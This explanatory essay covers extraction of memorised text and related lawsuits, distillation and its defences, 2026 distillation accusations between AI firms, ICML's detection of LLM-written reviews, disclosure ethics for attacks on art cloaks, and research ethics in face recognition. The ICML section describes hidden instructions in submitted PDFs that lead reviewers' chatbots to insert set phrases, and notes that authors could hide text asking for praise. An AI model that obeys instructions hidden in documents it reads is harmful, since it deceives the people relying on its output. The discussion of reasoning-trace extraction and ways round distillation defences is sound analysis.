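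The reasoning is similar to that for markers. If the accuser tries |*P*| prompts, and each has |*U*| plausible continuations that are about equally likely, the chance of producing the right one by accident is roughly |*P*| / |*U*|. If a passage has 50 words and the writer could have chosen between only two words at each point, there are about 10¹⁵ possible passages, and a million prompts would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of producing the right one. In real text, some continuations are likelier than others, so nobody can calculate the exact chance, but for a long and unusual passage it is negligible. A recited nursery rhyme would be much weaker evidence, as would a passage that the accuser had put into the prompt.

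If a model recites an article, the text was in its training data, but the company may have found it on another website that quoted the article in full. Failure to recite a text doesn't show that it was absent from the training data, because models memorise only part of what they train on and are more likely to memorise what occurs often. The method therefore works better for large newspapers and famous authors than for someone whose story appeared once on a small website.

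In court, extraction has mattered most for a different question, whether the model itself contains or supplies copies. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for songwriters, against OpenAI. Simple prompts had produced song lyrics, and the court held that the memorised lyrics in the model were themselves copies. A week earlier, in the Getty case, the High Court in London had held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it did not store the pictures. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided in California in June 2025, both sides agreed that Meta had trained on the plaintiffs' books. The failure of extraction helped Meta, because even prompts designed to extract the text had produced no more than about 50 words of any book.

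### Distillation

AI developers have a similar problem with copies of their models. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that it acquires similar abilities. Usually, someone sends the teacher many questions and trains the student to produce the same answers. Developers do this to their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, and OpenAI has sold it as a service. The most valuable outputs are reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, because they show the student the steps as well as the result.

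A developer can try to prove copying with a fingerprint, a secret question that it has trained its model to answer in an odd way. If the developer picked the answer at random from 1,000 options, a model that wasn't copied would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the same answer, as with the news site's string. This works well against a rival that has stolen the parameters. A student model distilled from the original is harder to catch, because it learned from ordinary questions and has probably never seen the secret one or its answer.

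A watermark in the outputs covers that case better. The developer uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words, and makes the model slightly favour the green ones. Readers don't notice the preference, but anyone with the key can detect it by counting the green words. Zhang and colleagues describe a passage in which a human writer would have used about nine green words and the watermarked text had 28, which would happen by chance about seven times in 10¹⁴. A student model trained on such text learns a weak form of the preference, and researchers have detected it when as little as 5 per cent of the training text was watermarked.

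Publishers can watermark their text too, but no publisher supplies 5 per cent of a large model's training data. A developer distilling a model may well take that much from a single teacher model. The watermark has the same limit as recited text, though, because customers post chatbot answers all over the web, and a rival's model could pick up the watermark there without the rival having opened an account.

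### Outputs that teach badly

A developer can also try to make a copy of a model worse instead of tracing it. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to alter a model's choice of words so that its reasoning stays useful to a reader but harms a student model trained on it. This is similar to how artists cloak their images against AI training, except that the developer is protecting a model's text.

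A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and then drawing one. Antidistillation sampling draws from an altered distribution:

probability of the next token ∝ exp(log *p* / *τ* + *λ*Δ)

Here *p* is the teacher's probability for the token, and *τ* is the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of token is. Δ estimates how much worse a student would become at some task, such as mathematics, after training on that token. *λ* sets the strength of the protection, and when it is zero the teacher writes normally. Suppose *τ* is 1 and the teacher gives one token a probability of 60 per cent and another 40 per cent. If *λ*Δ is zero for the first and 0.7 for the second, the probability of choosing the second rises to 57 per cent.

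Retraining a student for every candidate word would be far too slow, so Savani and colleagues estimate the effect using a stand-in for the unknown student. They work out which small change to the stand-in's parameters would make it worse at the task, and save a second copy with that change. They then compare the probabilities that the two copies give each candidate word. A word gets a higher Δ if the worsened copy gives it a higher probability, because training on a word moves a model's parameters towards values that make that word more probable.

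They tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and a 3-billion-parameter student from a different family than the stand-in, so the developer need not know who is copying. A developer can also make its outputs useless to students by raising the temperature, but the teacher's accuracy then had to fall to 20 per cent before the student gained nothing, compared with 70 per cent under antidistillation sampling. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) puts the trade-off at about a 40 per cent loss for the student against a 20 per cent loss for the teacher.

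This is a large improvement over temperature, but it still has a serious drawback, since paying customers get the worse answers too. The protection also may not last. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) object that earlier tests measured the student immediately after distillation, but a serious rival would keep training it. The normal next step is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. They tested the defence at strengths that reduced the teacher's performance by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. After reinforcement learning, students of the first two versions did almost as well as a student of the unaltered teacher, and better than if they had skipped distillation. Only the 86 per cent version did lasting damage, because the teacher had become so bad.

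Javaheri and colleagues think a company would not accept even a 10 per cent loss. Their models were small, with half a billion parameters in the student, and they tested only mathematics, so a large student might behave differently. But the result matches what happened to cloaks, where the copier also acts last. Javaheri and colleagues expect defences to work better if they look at many requests together, which a company can do but an artist can't.

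### What AI companies reported in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. In some requests, DeepSeek asked for inoffensive versions of questions about dissidents and party leaders, which Anthropic took to be training material for a model that avoids censored topics.

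In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, three US agencies, including the FBI, named six Chinese companies in a joint warning (Defense One, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). At the end of that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The Chinese Embassy in Washington had denied similar accusations earlier, TechRadar reported.

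Anthropic's evidence that rivals distilled its models consists mainly of internet addresses, payment records and the timing of requests. Outsiders cannot inspect most of it, although Anthropic says that other companies saw the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic also stands to benefit from the accusations, because it supports limits on chip exports to China and argues that distillation explains part of the progress that others cite against those limits. The accusations may still be true. Novelists who suspect that a model was trained on their books have no records comparable to the logs that a company can use to accuse a rival.

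By autumn the companies were reporting success. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), early evidence suggested that new methods had cut the data distillers obtained by 90 to 99 per cent. The methods mainly hide Claude's reasoning. In a test that 许 described in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news article, a student model trained on full reasoning scored 80.4 per cent on a standard set of programming tasks, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8 per cent. If the models had no further training after distillation, this gap may overstate the protection, because Javaheri and colleagues found that summaries helped a student model about as much as full reasoning once the student was trained further.

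OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, from November, describes a similar combination of safeguards and account monitoring. In *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, O'Shei (2026) reports that in an internal test, attempts to extract hidden reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 per cent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. Near-zero success rates have risen sharply before when attackers adapted to the defence, so the reliability of this result depends heavily on how hard OpenAI's testers tried.

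These defences also affect people who are not copying anything. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to notice when an automated process is going wrong, perhaps before it deletes something. Anthropic's filter blocks fewer than one legitimate request in 1,000, but the company still charges for the requests it blocks. Javaheri and colleagues add that a mathematician and a distiller may ask for the same proof, and leaving out steps would hurt both. A single request may not distinguish the two, but the operator can see each customer's whole history. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt, and says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing distillers' business.

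### Hidden instructions in peer review

Universities and conferences use such methods too. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had two policies for the researchers who reviewed its submissions. Policy A banned language models, and Policy B allowed reviewers to use them to understand a paper and polish a review. One stated aim of ICML's *LLM Policy* is to respect authors "who do not want to have their papers fed to LLMs". Authors could require Policy A, and the conference assigned it only to reviewers who had chosen it or accepted either policy.

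*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers then checked. For each paper, they drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF, which a human reader would not see, telling any language model to include both phrases in its review. This is prompt injection, normally a way to attack a system, and the random draw serves the same purpose as the news site's string. The chance of drawing any given pair was below one in ten billion. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review under Policy A at 0.0001.

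They found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1 per cent of all reviews, and a person checked each one. The conference rejected 497 papers by 398 of these reviewers, who had to review because they had submitted work themselves. It first gave the number of these reviewers as 506, and corrected it on 26 March. It also deleted the reviews and removed 51 people who had used a language model for more than half of their reviews.

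The low error rate means that coincidence cannot explain the phrases, but the check could still miss reviewers who used a chatbot. The method was public for almost the whole review period, models did not always obey the hidden instruction, and a reviewer who rewrote the text would have escaped detection. The conference mostly caught reviewers who pasted the paper into a chatbot and submitted its output unchanged. The penalty also fell on co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague wrote the review. An author could misuse the same method by hiding text that asks a careless reviewer's chatbot for praise.

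### What makes copying unauthorised

The mathematics of a random marker is the same whether a news site, a conference or an AI company uses it, and so is the idea of altering one's work so that models learn badly from it. In all these cases, permission separates enforcement from attack. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines adversarial distillation as "systematic and unauthorized use" of a model's outputs or reasoning to improve another model, and Anthropic's definition depends on the lack of "authorization of the original model's developers". OpenAI's wording would also describe much of how image generators came about if the model's outputs were replaced with an illustrator's pictures. Lichtenberg (2026) placed Anthropic's complaint in a long debate about where fraud ends and normal industry practice begins. Anyone who calls such use unauthorised has to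 explain whose permission was necessary and why.

One possible standard is consent. The ICML case is clear because ICML asked both sides beforehand, and the reviewers it punished had agreed to the rule they broke. But requiring consent in every case would be too strict. A critic may quote a novel without asking, and a lender that discriminates will never agree to let an auditor copy its model. Consent could be the default, with exceptions for criticism and scrutiny, but those exceptions would need another justification.

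Contract is a narrower standard. Someone who opens an account accepts the company's terms, and someone who opens 20,000 accounts under false names also deceives the company, whether or not distillation is itself wrong. But a contract binds only those who enter it, so it favours whoever can make people sign before giving them access. An AI company can do this easily, but an illustrator who needs strangers to see her pictures cannot. By this standard, the company's outputs are protected and her work mostly is not, though she may have put more of herself into it.

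The law does not settle the matter either, because it differs between countries and is still changing. It sometimes treats how material was obtained separately from how it was used, although "unauthorised" can describe both. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. A court could similarly accept distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, but object to obtaining those answers through fake accounts. American copyright also protects only what humans create, so a developer may have weaker rights to its chatbot's answers than an illustrator has to her drawings.

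A company may train its chatbot on work it scraped without permission, then forbid customers in its terms to train competing models on the chatbot's answers. If a rival does so anyway and the company objects that it never consented, it has to admit that the people whose work it scraped could have made the same objection. It could instead claim breach of contract. That would be a good case against a rival that accepted the terms, but it would have no such case against one that found the answers on a public website, as the company found its own training material.

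The company could reply that the two kinds of copying differ, because its chatbot learned from millions of works and replaces none in particular, while a distilled model competes directly with its teacher. This argument has some merit, but it is weaker for image generators, because a mimic's fine-tuned model competes directly with the artist it imitates.

Anthropic's safety argument is better. The company warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards against, for example, helping to develop biological weapons. If that is right, it is a strong reason to prevent some distillation, regardless of who owns the answers. The same reason would apply to a licensed copy without safeguards, but not to a student model that had learned only to summarise meetings, even though a ban on all competing models would forbid that model too.

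However, the rival cannot defend itself by pointing to the company's record, because its student model has inherited whatever the teacher model learned from the authors, and neither company pays them. An author can consistently object to both companies. The first company can object to fake accounts and missing safeguards without taking a view on scraping, but it can hardly object to training without permission as such.

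## When to publish an attack on a tool that people rely on

A researcher who finds a way to remove a cloak has to decide whom to tell, and when. The usual practice in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher privately tells the people who can repair the system, gives them time to do so, and then publishes. If nobody else has found the weakness, they can fix it before anyone exploits it. A deadline, often 90 days, keeps them from putting off the repair indefinitely.

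Delaying publication of an attack works well when the weakness is in a website, because the owner can fix it for everybody at once. The benefit of a delay is less clear when the weakness is in an image cloak, since nobody can repair the pictures that people have already posted.

### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini, one of the four researchers who broke Glaze, proposed in *Why I attack* (2024) that the harder a weakness is to repair, the sooner the researcher should publish it. A faulty web server is at the easy end of this scale, and a method for breaking AES, an encryption standard used worldwide, is at the hard end. A new cipher could protect new messages, but anyone who had saved old encrypted files could still use the method to read them. If the researcher delayed publication, more people would encrypt their files with the broken cipher.

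Most of Carlini's own cases fit the rule. In one attack, he and his colleagues poisoned training data for less than $100. Public image collections are often lists of web addresses, and some of these addresses pointed to domains whose registration had expired. Anyone who bought the domains could replace the images, and developers would then download the replacements and train on them. The researchers warned the collections' maintainers, who added checks on the downloaded files before the attack became public.

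Another attack copied part of a language model behind ChatGPT for a few hundred dollars. It relied on a detail of the interface, so OpenAI could change the interface before Carlini published. Someone else found the same attack independently and published it a week later, which suggests that the method would not have stayed secret for long. Carlini also gave OpenAI 90 days to respond to an attack that extracted training data from ChatGPT. When a developer has already released a model to the public, Carlini publishes such attacks at once, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

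The exception is a flaw Carlini found as a first-year student at Berkeley, in the system students used to enrol in courses. If a student visited a web page he controlled, he could change their enrolment. With a second flaw, in the university's email program, he could have sent everyone a message that withdrew them from the university when they opened it. Both flaws were of a kind programmers can easily repair, but the people who built the enrolment system had left and nobody there could fix it, so he kept quiet for four years.

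He waited because the students had to use the system whatever they knew about it, and no other university was likely to adopt something so old, so publishing would have helped only attackers. Under a rule that considered only whether a repair was likely, he should have published quickly. The case suggests a better rule, which is to ask who could do something useful with the information. Makers may be able to repair the tool, and users may be able to stop relying on it. Artists who learn that a cloak is weak can keep their next picture offline, which is a reason to tell them even if the makers can do nothing.

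### The dispute over Glaze

Carlini concluded that publishing the attack on Glaze as early as possible was "strictly better". A new version of Glaze does not change the copies that mimics have already saved, so each day of delay could put more pictures at risk.

Carlini wrote the post a day after someone forwarded him messages that Ben Zhao, who co-leads the Glaze team, had written about him on a public Discord server with 15,000 members. By Carlini's account, Zhao thinks Carlini does not care about improving security, and had said much the same a year earlier. Carlini had already broken several of the Chicago laboratory's defences.

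Carlini concedes that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys puzzles, and that people who are driven to do good are better people than he is. But he also says that he spends a lot of time trying to limit the damage from his work, and that nobody can fix a system without knowing that it is broken. His motives do not settle when to publish, because a researcher can choose the right time or wait too long whether they love puzzles or care deeply about artists.

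Zhao's side has a better argument than the one about motives. The Glaze team says on its website that the tool is not a permanent solution. They hope it will protect artists while they wait for new laws, which could take years and come too late. On this view, a published attack shortens that protection and harms artists, who had no say in when it was published. The team also keeps the source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. This goes against cryptographers' advice not to rely on secret methods, and it did not stop Hönig and colleagues, who ran the published Windows program without seeing the code.

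In its reply to the paper, the Glaze team thanks the researchers for "responsibly disclosing" the attack before making it public, and does not ask for a later publication date. Its main objection is to what it took to be the paper's view of imperfect tools. Both sides agree that the team saw the work before publication, but the attackers give different reasons for sharing it. Carlini says the draft let the team check for errors, while the paper says the tools' makers needed to decide what was best for their users.

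Besides checking for errors, the team announced version 2.1 for release on the day of its reply. A cloak is therefore partly repairable, because an update may protect pictures that artists have not yet posted, at least until someone breaks the update. This justifies giving the makers a short notice period if they can use it to prepare a new version, but not waiting indefinitely for a cloak that nobody can break.

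A tool's makers can also warn its users, which Carlini's rule leaves out. The Glaze team can reach many artists who would never read a conference paper, because the program regularly checks for updates and its home page invites artists to join a mailing list. This is a reason to tell the makers about an attack first, even when they have nothing to repair, provided they pass the warning on.

The artists had little part in the decision to publish. A few of those Hönig and colleagues approached acknowledged that the attack worked on their own styles, but they were too few for a statistical test. The others may have been reluctant to take part because they trusted the tools, distrusted the researchers or feared that the study would help mimics, so their reluctance does not show that they wanted the results kept secret. The researchers limited one risk by keeping the contemporary artists anonymous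 unless they had agreed to appear in the paper.

### Whether the researcher's employer matters

Carlini worked for Google DeepMind when the paper came out, and Google makes image generators. The other three authors were at ETH Zurich, a university. The Glaze team did not raise Carlini's employment in its reply, but an artist could reasonably ask why an AI company's employee was breaking a tool that artists use against AI companies.

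How much Carlini's employment matters depends on which part of the work is in doubt. It gives readers little reason to doubt the measurements, because who pays a researcher does not change whether a method removes a cloak. The Glaze team confirmed that the attack had a significant effect on version 1, and university researchers with no company co-authors later defeated similar tools.

Working in the industry could matter more for which subjects researchers choose and how they decide what to do with the results. Employees can find some problems more interesting than others without any interference from their company. Someone who sees cloaks mainly as a technical puzzle may also give less weight to two years of partial protection than an illustrator would. These are good reasons to ask people outside the industry about when to publish.

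Carlini's attacks on ChatGPT do not prove that he is independent, because he worked at Google, which competes with OpenAI. His wider work on extracting training data is better evidence, because it can embarrass any developer, including Google. Authors have also relied on this kind of extraction in lawsuits against AI companies.

The makers of Glaze have an interest too. Glaze is free, and Zhao writes that he does not want to profit from it, but a laboratory's reputation can still depend on a famous tool. Both teams have reasons to interpret the evidence in their own favour, so it makes sense to trust their measurements more than their advice to artists.

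### What a 90-day delay changes

Suppose artists post 10,000 cloaked pictures a day. If a researcher waits 90 days before publishing an attack, artists will post another 900,000 pictures with a cloak that the researcher knows is weak. Publishing at once could protect those pictures, but only if artists hear about the attack and keep them offline. It would also give the method to mimics who lacked it, and they could use it on everything already online.

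Some invented figures make the comparison easier:

- The tool has been in use for 450 days, so there are 4.5 million cloaked pictures online.
- Once the attack is public, mimics copy one picture in 1,000 every 90 days. A picture remains interesting to them for ten such periods, or about two and a half years.
- If the researcher publishes at once, artists keep half of the next 900,000 pictures offline.
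- No mimic has a working method before publication.

Publishing the attack immediately keeps 450,000 pictures offline. Mimics would eventually have copied about 1 per cent of them, so the warning prevents some 4,500 copies. However, mimics can also start on the 4.5 million older pictures 90 days sooner, which adds 4,500 copies and cancels out the benefit.

Whether it is better to publish at once or wait depends on how many artists act on the warning and how many mimics needed the publication. The rate of copying does not affect the choice, because doubling it doubles both the copies that publishing causes and the copies it prevents. If half of the copying would come from people who already had a method, the number caused falls to 2,250, and it is better to publish at once. If artists keep only a tenth of the new pictures offline, the number prevented falls to 900, and waiting is better unless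 more than four fifths of the copying would come from people who already had a method.

The age of the tool also matters, and the best time to attack a cloak is before many people use it. After only 45 days, there would be 450,000 pictures online, and publishing at once would add 450 copies while preventing 4,500. Carlini makes a similar point about new encryption schemes, which have no users on the day they come out and may gain some every day after that.

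This calculation leaves out the commissions that artists lose when they do not post, and counting them would favour waiting. It also leaves out the benefits of an update. If the makers can prepare one in three weeks, a three-week delay may do more good than the figures suggest, but the remaining 69 days add little.

Mimics probably had some of what they needed to attack Glaze before the 2024 paper. Most of the tools used in its attack were older than the cloaks, and another group had published an attack called IMPRESS in late 2023, after sharing its paper and code with the Glaze team. But earlier studies had tried similar methods and reported that they did not work. A mimic who had read those studies might have given up, so some people probably learned how to copy cloaked art from the 2024 paper.

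Nobody has measured how many artists changed what they posted after reading about the attack. Prompt publication still seems the better choice, because mimics needed little skill to get past Glaze and artists had no good way to find this out themselves. But it was not "strictly better", since it probably harmed some artists whose work was already online.

### When the stakes or the secret are different

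The decision is harder if the people who rely on the cloak are protesters. Suppose that they cloak the photographs on their social media accounts so that a police face recogniser will learn the wrong faces, and that they risk arrest if it identifies them. Only the police's ability to defeat the cloak matters now. If they can't yet defeat it, publication may allow them to identify everyone whose cloaked photographs they have saved. Like the Berkeley students, those people can't withdraw from the system. But if the police can already defeat the cloak, withholding the attack encourages protesters to march with their faces uncovered.

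A researcher usually cannot find out which is true. Carlini accepts that researchers perhaps should not publish an attack that would get someone killed, but asks what to do if silence would cause more deaths. A researcher could reduce the dilemma by warning users without publishing the method. The researcher could show the attack to the makers of the cloak, who could then tell users that the cloak no longer works without explaining why. Protesters could cover their faces at the next march, and the police would learn only that a weakness exists.

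A warning that leaves out the method seems the best first step when exposure means prison, though some users might not believe it without evidence and the police might take it as a reason to look for the weakness. Keeping the method secret for longer might not help much, because an operator can get past face cloaks just by upgrading to a newer recogniser.

In the opposite case, AI companies already know about the weakness. In *The Adversarial Mind*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini argues that researchers should show how easy attacks are because others who know will not write the papers. If the companies that a cloak is supposed to stop already know how to remove it, keeping the attack secret mainly misleads the cloak's users. This argument is stronger for publishing an attack on Nightshade, whose targets are companies, than one on Glaze, whose targets include people copying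 an artist at home, because a large company may know how to remove a cloak long before a hobbyist does.

A researcher can also publish a paper without the code, which delays people who cannot write the program themselves and sometimes even those who can. The Glaze team's version of the attack, for example, produced worse pictures than the original code. But the delay is probably getting shorter, since AI agents can now devise some attacks without human help. Withholding the code also makes it harder for the designers of other cloaks to test their work, and some of the attack's victims may be relying on those cloaks.

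### How later researchers disclosed their attacks

According to the LightShed project page, anyone who wants the code has to email Hanna Foerster at Cambridge, who grants access only for research. In Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*, her colleague Phillip Rieger says that the work "wasn't intended as a real attack" on the tools or on artists. The team told the tools' makers about the weaknesses and hoped that the news would also reach artists. Its universities helped by publicising the results.

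Restricting the code could not keep the method secret, because a skilled copier could make training examples with the public cloaking programs, as Foerster and colleagues did. The restriction mainly hindered people who wanted a finished tool. That still helps artists, because someone who mimics an illustrator for fun may not be willing to train a detector first.

In 2026, Pleimling and colleagues used general image models to remove protections, and they made their code and data public. Before submitting their paper, they told the makers of all six schemes about the weaknesses, and they attacked no system in public use. They say they released the code after checking that it posed "no safety concerns". That claim is hard to reconcile with their own warning that people with little skill could use the attack. A better defence of the release is that a copier does not need the code, since a plain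 request to an image model is enough.

The two teams' choices suit their methods. LightShed required specialised training, so withholding the code could deter some copiers, whereas the later attack was simple enough for anyone to repeat from a one-sentence description. Notifying the makers may also have been more useful for some of the six schemes than for others. The developer of a watermark for AI-generated images can put a better one on all its model's future images, but an artist who has posted a portfolio protected by Mist cannot do anything about copies that others have already made.

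The later paper also made restricting access to LightShed's code less useful. In its tests on Mist, general image models removed the protection better than LightShed did, so by 2026 a copier who wanted to get past Mist had little reason to ask Foerster for the code.

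## How researchers should weigh effects on the public

Universities check how researchers treat study volunteers, and companies have obligations to their customers. A woman whom a police camera picks out of a crowd is usually neither a volunteer nor a customer of the people who improved the camera's software, so it is less clear what they owe her.

American rules on research ethics give researchers little guidance on weighing effects on the public. They protect "human subjects", roughly the people a researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher obtains. A team that trains a face recogniser on published photographs may have no human subjects in this sense, even if police forces later use its work on millions of people. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) proposed a broader test for research on computers and networks, based on whether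 the work could harm people, including those who take no part in it. The report adapted three principles from medical research: respect for persons, beneficence (doing more good than harm) and justice. It added a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

Before applying the principles, researchers are supposed to list everyone the work could affect. *The Menlo Report* suggests categories such as users, network owners, criminals and society. It describes the police as protecting the public and benefiting from research that makes them more effective. Someone who filled in the list mechanically could therefore count a better recogniser as a benefit to the police and overlook a protester the police want to silence.

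### Outcomes and rights

*Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems* (Kohno, Acar and Loh, 2023) compares two ways of making such decisions. Consequentialists compare the results of each option. Utilitarians, a common type of consequentialist, choose the option that produces the most well-being overall. Deontologists consider the researcher's duties and other people's rights. Those in the tradition of Immanuel Kant reject using anyone merely as a means to someone else's benefit.

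The two approaches can give opposite answers. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, researchers find a security flaw in a medical implant that adds ten years to a patient's life. The manufacturer has closed, nobody can repair the flaw, and nobody will exploit it. If the researchers reveal it, some frightened patients will have the implant removed and die earlier. A utilitarian would therefore keep quiet, but a Kantian would tell patients even if most would rather not know, because they have a right to decide about their own bodies with full information.

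In another case, a company matches applicants with jobs in a way that may be racially biased. Thieves publish its records, and many applicants ask everyone to delete them. A research group still has a copy, which could reveal any bias and help far more future applicants. A utilitarian would study the data, while a Kantian would refuse to. Anyone who trains a recognition model on photographs that people never offered for that purpose faces a similar choice.

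Kohno and colleagues removed nearly all uncertainty from these cases to make the disagreement visible. In practice, researchers rarely know what an attacker will do, and they have to guess even when they reason from rights. If revealing the implant's flaw might lead to attacks, the Kantian also has to consider the rights of the patients who would be attacked.

The paper recommends a procedure called ethics modelling but does not choose between the approaches. In ethics modelling, researchers list the people affected, what each stands to lose, and how each possible decision would change their welfare and rights. They should do this before they decide, because otherwise they can easily pick the convenient option and then find a theory that supports it.

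### A duty to do good

*The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) argues that scientists should try to promote the social good as well as avoid harm, because their work changes society, they understand that work better than the public does, and the public pays for much of it. Rogaway made this argument in a lecture to fellow cryptographers two years after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American mass surveillance.

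Rogaway complained mainly about what his whole field had neglected. He compared two papers from the early 1980s that had been cited about equally often. David Chaum's showed how to send email without revealing who was writing to whom, and Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali's gave a mathematical definition of secure encryption. The ten most cited papers that built on each appeared in entirely different places, with Chaum's successors mostly outside the main cryptography conferences. Rogaway rejected the explanation that Chaum's problem was less suited to rigorous mathematics, since others later treated it rigorously. He thought cryptographers had pushed aside a problem that mattered to ordinary people.

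In research on attacks and defences, someone following the narrow duty might decline to make a police camera harder to fool, while someone following the wide duty would ask why so few people at the centre of the field work on tools like cloaks.

### The case against a wide duty

Researchers often cannot tell whom their work will help. Adversarial training seems to help surveillance operators, but Fawkes also needed it to produce cloaks that worked on recognisers not used to make them. A student who refused to work on adversarial training out of concern for protesters would have held back a tool for protecting them. Rogaway concedes that it can be impossible to foresee whether a line of work will do good or harm.

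Refusing may also achieve nothing. If another group is about to publish the same method, the researcher who holds back loses a paper without making the protester any safer.

The most serious objection concerns free inquiry. The literary theorist Stanley Fish, whom Rogaway quotes as an opponent, tells academics that their job is to interpret the world and not to change it. A stronger version of this view is that voters and courts should decide whether the police may identify people in a crowd, and that unelected researchers who settle the question by withholding methods are exercising a power nobody gave them. The researchers' own politics would not always prevail, either. Letting reviewers reject papers because they help the police would also let them reject papers because they help people hide from the police, and in many countries officials would want to make that decision themselves.

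It is hard to foresee how research will be used, but harder for some work than for other work. Someone who designs software to identify people wearing scarves knows much more about who will use it than someone who finds a faster way to train any neural network. It seems reasonable to expect researchers to think more about effects on the public the closer their work comes to a particular use.

The argument that others would publish anyway is weaker than it seems, because it reduces researchers' credit for the benefits as well as their responsibility for the harm. If a rival group would publish the same method six months later, the first group is responsible for only six months of each. If the harm was greater than the benefit before this adjustment, it usually still is afterwards. Researchers who describe their work as important in grant applications also cannot easily defend it as inevitable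 when someone asks about its effects.

A duty that researchers apply to themselves affects free inquiry differently from a test that reviewers apply to them. Rogaway wants academics to use their freedom to choose problems that matter, which does not restrict colleagues who choose differently. Politics already affects academics' choices, because funders have their own aims. By his count, the Department of Defense funded under 15 per cent of the American-funded papers at the main cryptography conference in 2000–2010 and 65 per cent in 2012–2015.

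Where a legislature has debated face recognition and set limits that courts enforce, researchers have good reason to respect its decision. But a published method is available everywhere, including in countries where the people being watched have no meaningful vote, so researchers who publish cannot rely on the safeguards of their own country.

On balance, the arguments support a wide duty to consider effects on the public for individuals choosing what to work on, and a much narrower one for reviewers deciding what others may publish. Rogaway goes too far when he calls it "morally bankrupt" to refuse to steer the changes one's work brings about, since some people do useful work without any social purpose. But none of the three objections refutes his view that researchers should at least ask how their work affects the public.

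### Recognising covered faces

Suppose a university team has developed a method that lets face recognition work on people wearing masks or scarves. Such research exists. The protest scenario that Albert and colleagues described cites a 2016 method designed for partly hidden faces and a 2019 study of recognition from incomplete ones. Ethics modelling would begin with a list like this one:

| Who | What the method changes for them | Whether they can refuse |
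|---|---|---|
| Phone owners and travellers in masks | They can identify themselves without uncovering their faces | Usually, by using a code or showing a passport |
| Victims of masked robbers | The police are more likely to find the robber | They have no need to |
| Protesters | A mask no longer keeps them anonymous | Only by staying at home |
| People who cover their faces for health or religion | Cameras can follow them as they follow everyone else | No |
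| Innocent people who resemble a suspect | The system may now flag them even when they are masked | No |

The people who most clearly benefit from AI systems can usually refuse them, but most of the people harmed have no such choice. Consent is therefore much better evidence of how phones affect people than of how street cameras do.

A consequentialist would try to count a method's benefits and harms. Suppose 100,000 masked people walk past a city's cameras and the police are looking for 20 of them. The old software skipped covered faces. The new method finds 18 of the 20 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, or about 100 people. About 85 per cent of the 118 people it flags are therefore innocent. That might be acceptable if the 20 are dangerous and an officer checks each match carefully. It would be much worse if the police arrested people on the match alone, and worse still if the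 20 were the organisers of a peaceful march, because then the correct matches would do harm too.

Under the rights approach, the police clearly should not identify people in order to stop them from protesting peacefully. It is less clear how the approach applies to the researchers, who identify nobody themselves and may never learn who used their work. There is a more direct objection to their training data if they collected photographs of masked people without asking them, because they then used those people for a purpose that many would reject, whatever happened afterwards.

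Withholding the method might not make much difference. When people began wearing masks in the Covid-19 pandemic, the American standards agency NIST found that even the best existing face recognisers had error rates of 5 to 50 per cent on faces with masks drawn over them. Within months, companies had submitted much better versions because customers wanted them. A government with money could buy one of these, so the university's method would mainly help police forces that could not afford one, or governments that the companies refused to sell to.

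Some of the benefits also do not depend on publication. In 2022 Apple let people unlock some iPhones while wearing a mask, using the area around the eyes and a camera that measures depth from close up, which an ordinary street camera cannot do. A team that mainly wants to help phone owners could therefore work on a method that needs the user's cooperation. This would keep most of the benefit and avoid much of the harm, so both approaches to ethics favour it over a general method.

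If the team has already finished the general method, what it releases matters more than whether it publishes. A trained model is the most dangerous part to release, since a small police force could install it the same day and nobody could recall it. Code without a trained model takes more skill and computing power to use, though less than it used to now that AI agents can write and run such programs. Withholding the photographs would protect the people in them, but it would not much slow someone copying the method, because they could draw masks on ordinary pictures as NIST did.

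A licence could allow use in phones and forbid use in surveillance. This might influence an established vendor that worries about lawsuits and its reputation, but it would have no effect on a government that arrests peaceful protesters. A university would also seldom find out about a breach or have the money to sue.

The team also has a reason to publish something, because protesters who trust their masks, like the patients in the implant case, have a claim to know whether the masks hide their identity, and here the knowledge may help them. The team could report how often its method identifies people in different kinds of covering and keep the trained model to itself. This would give the police some information, but probably less than they could learn by testing a commercial product.

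### What vendors and practitioners can do

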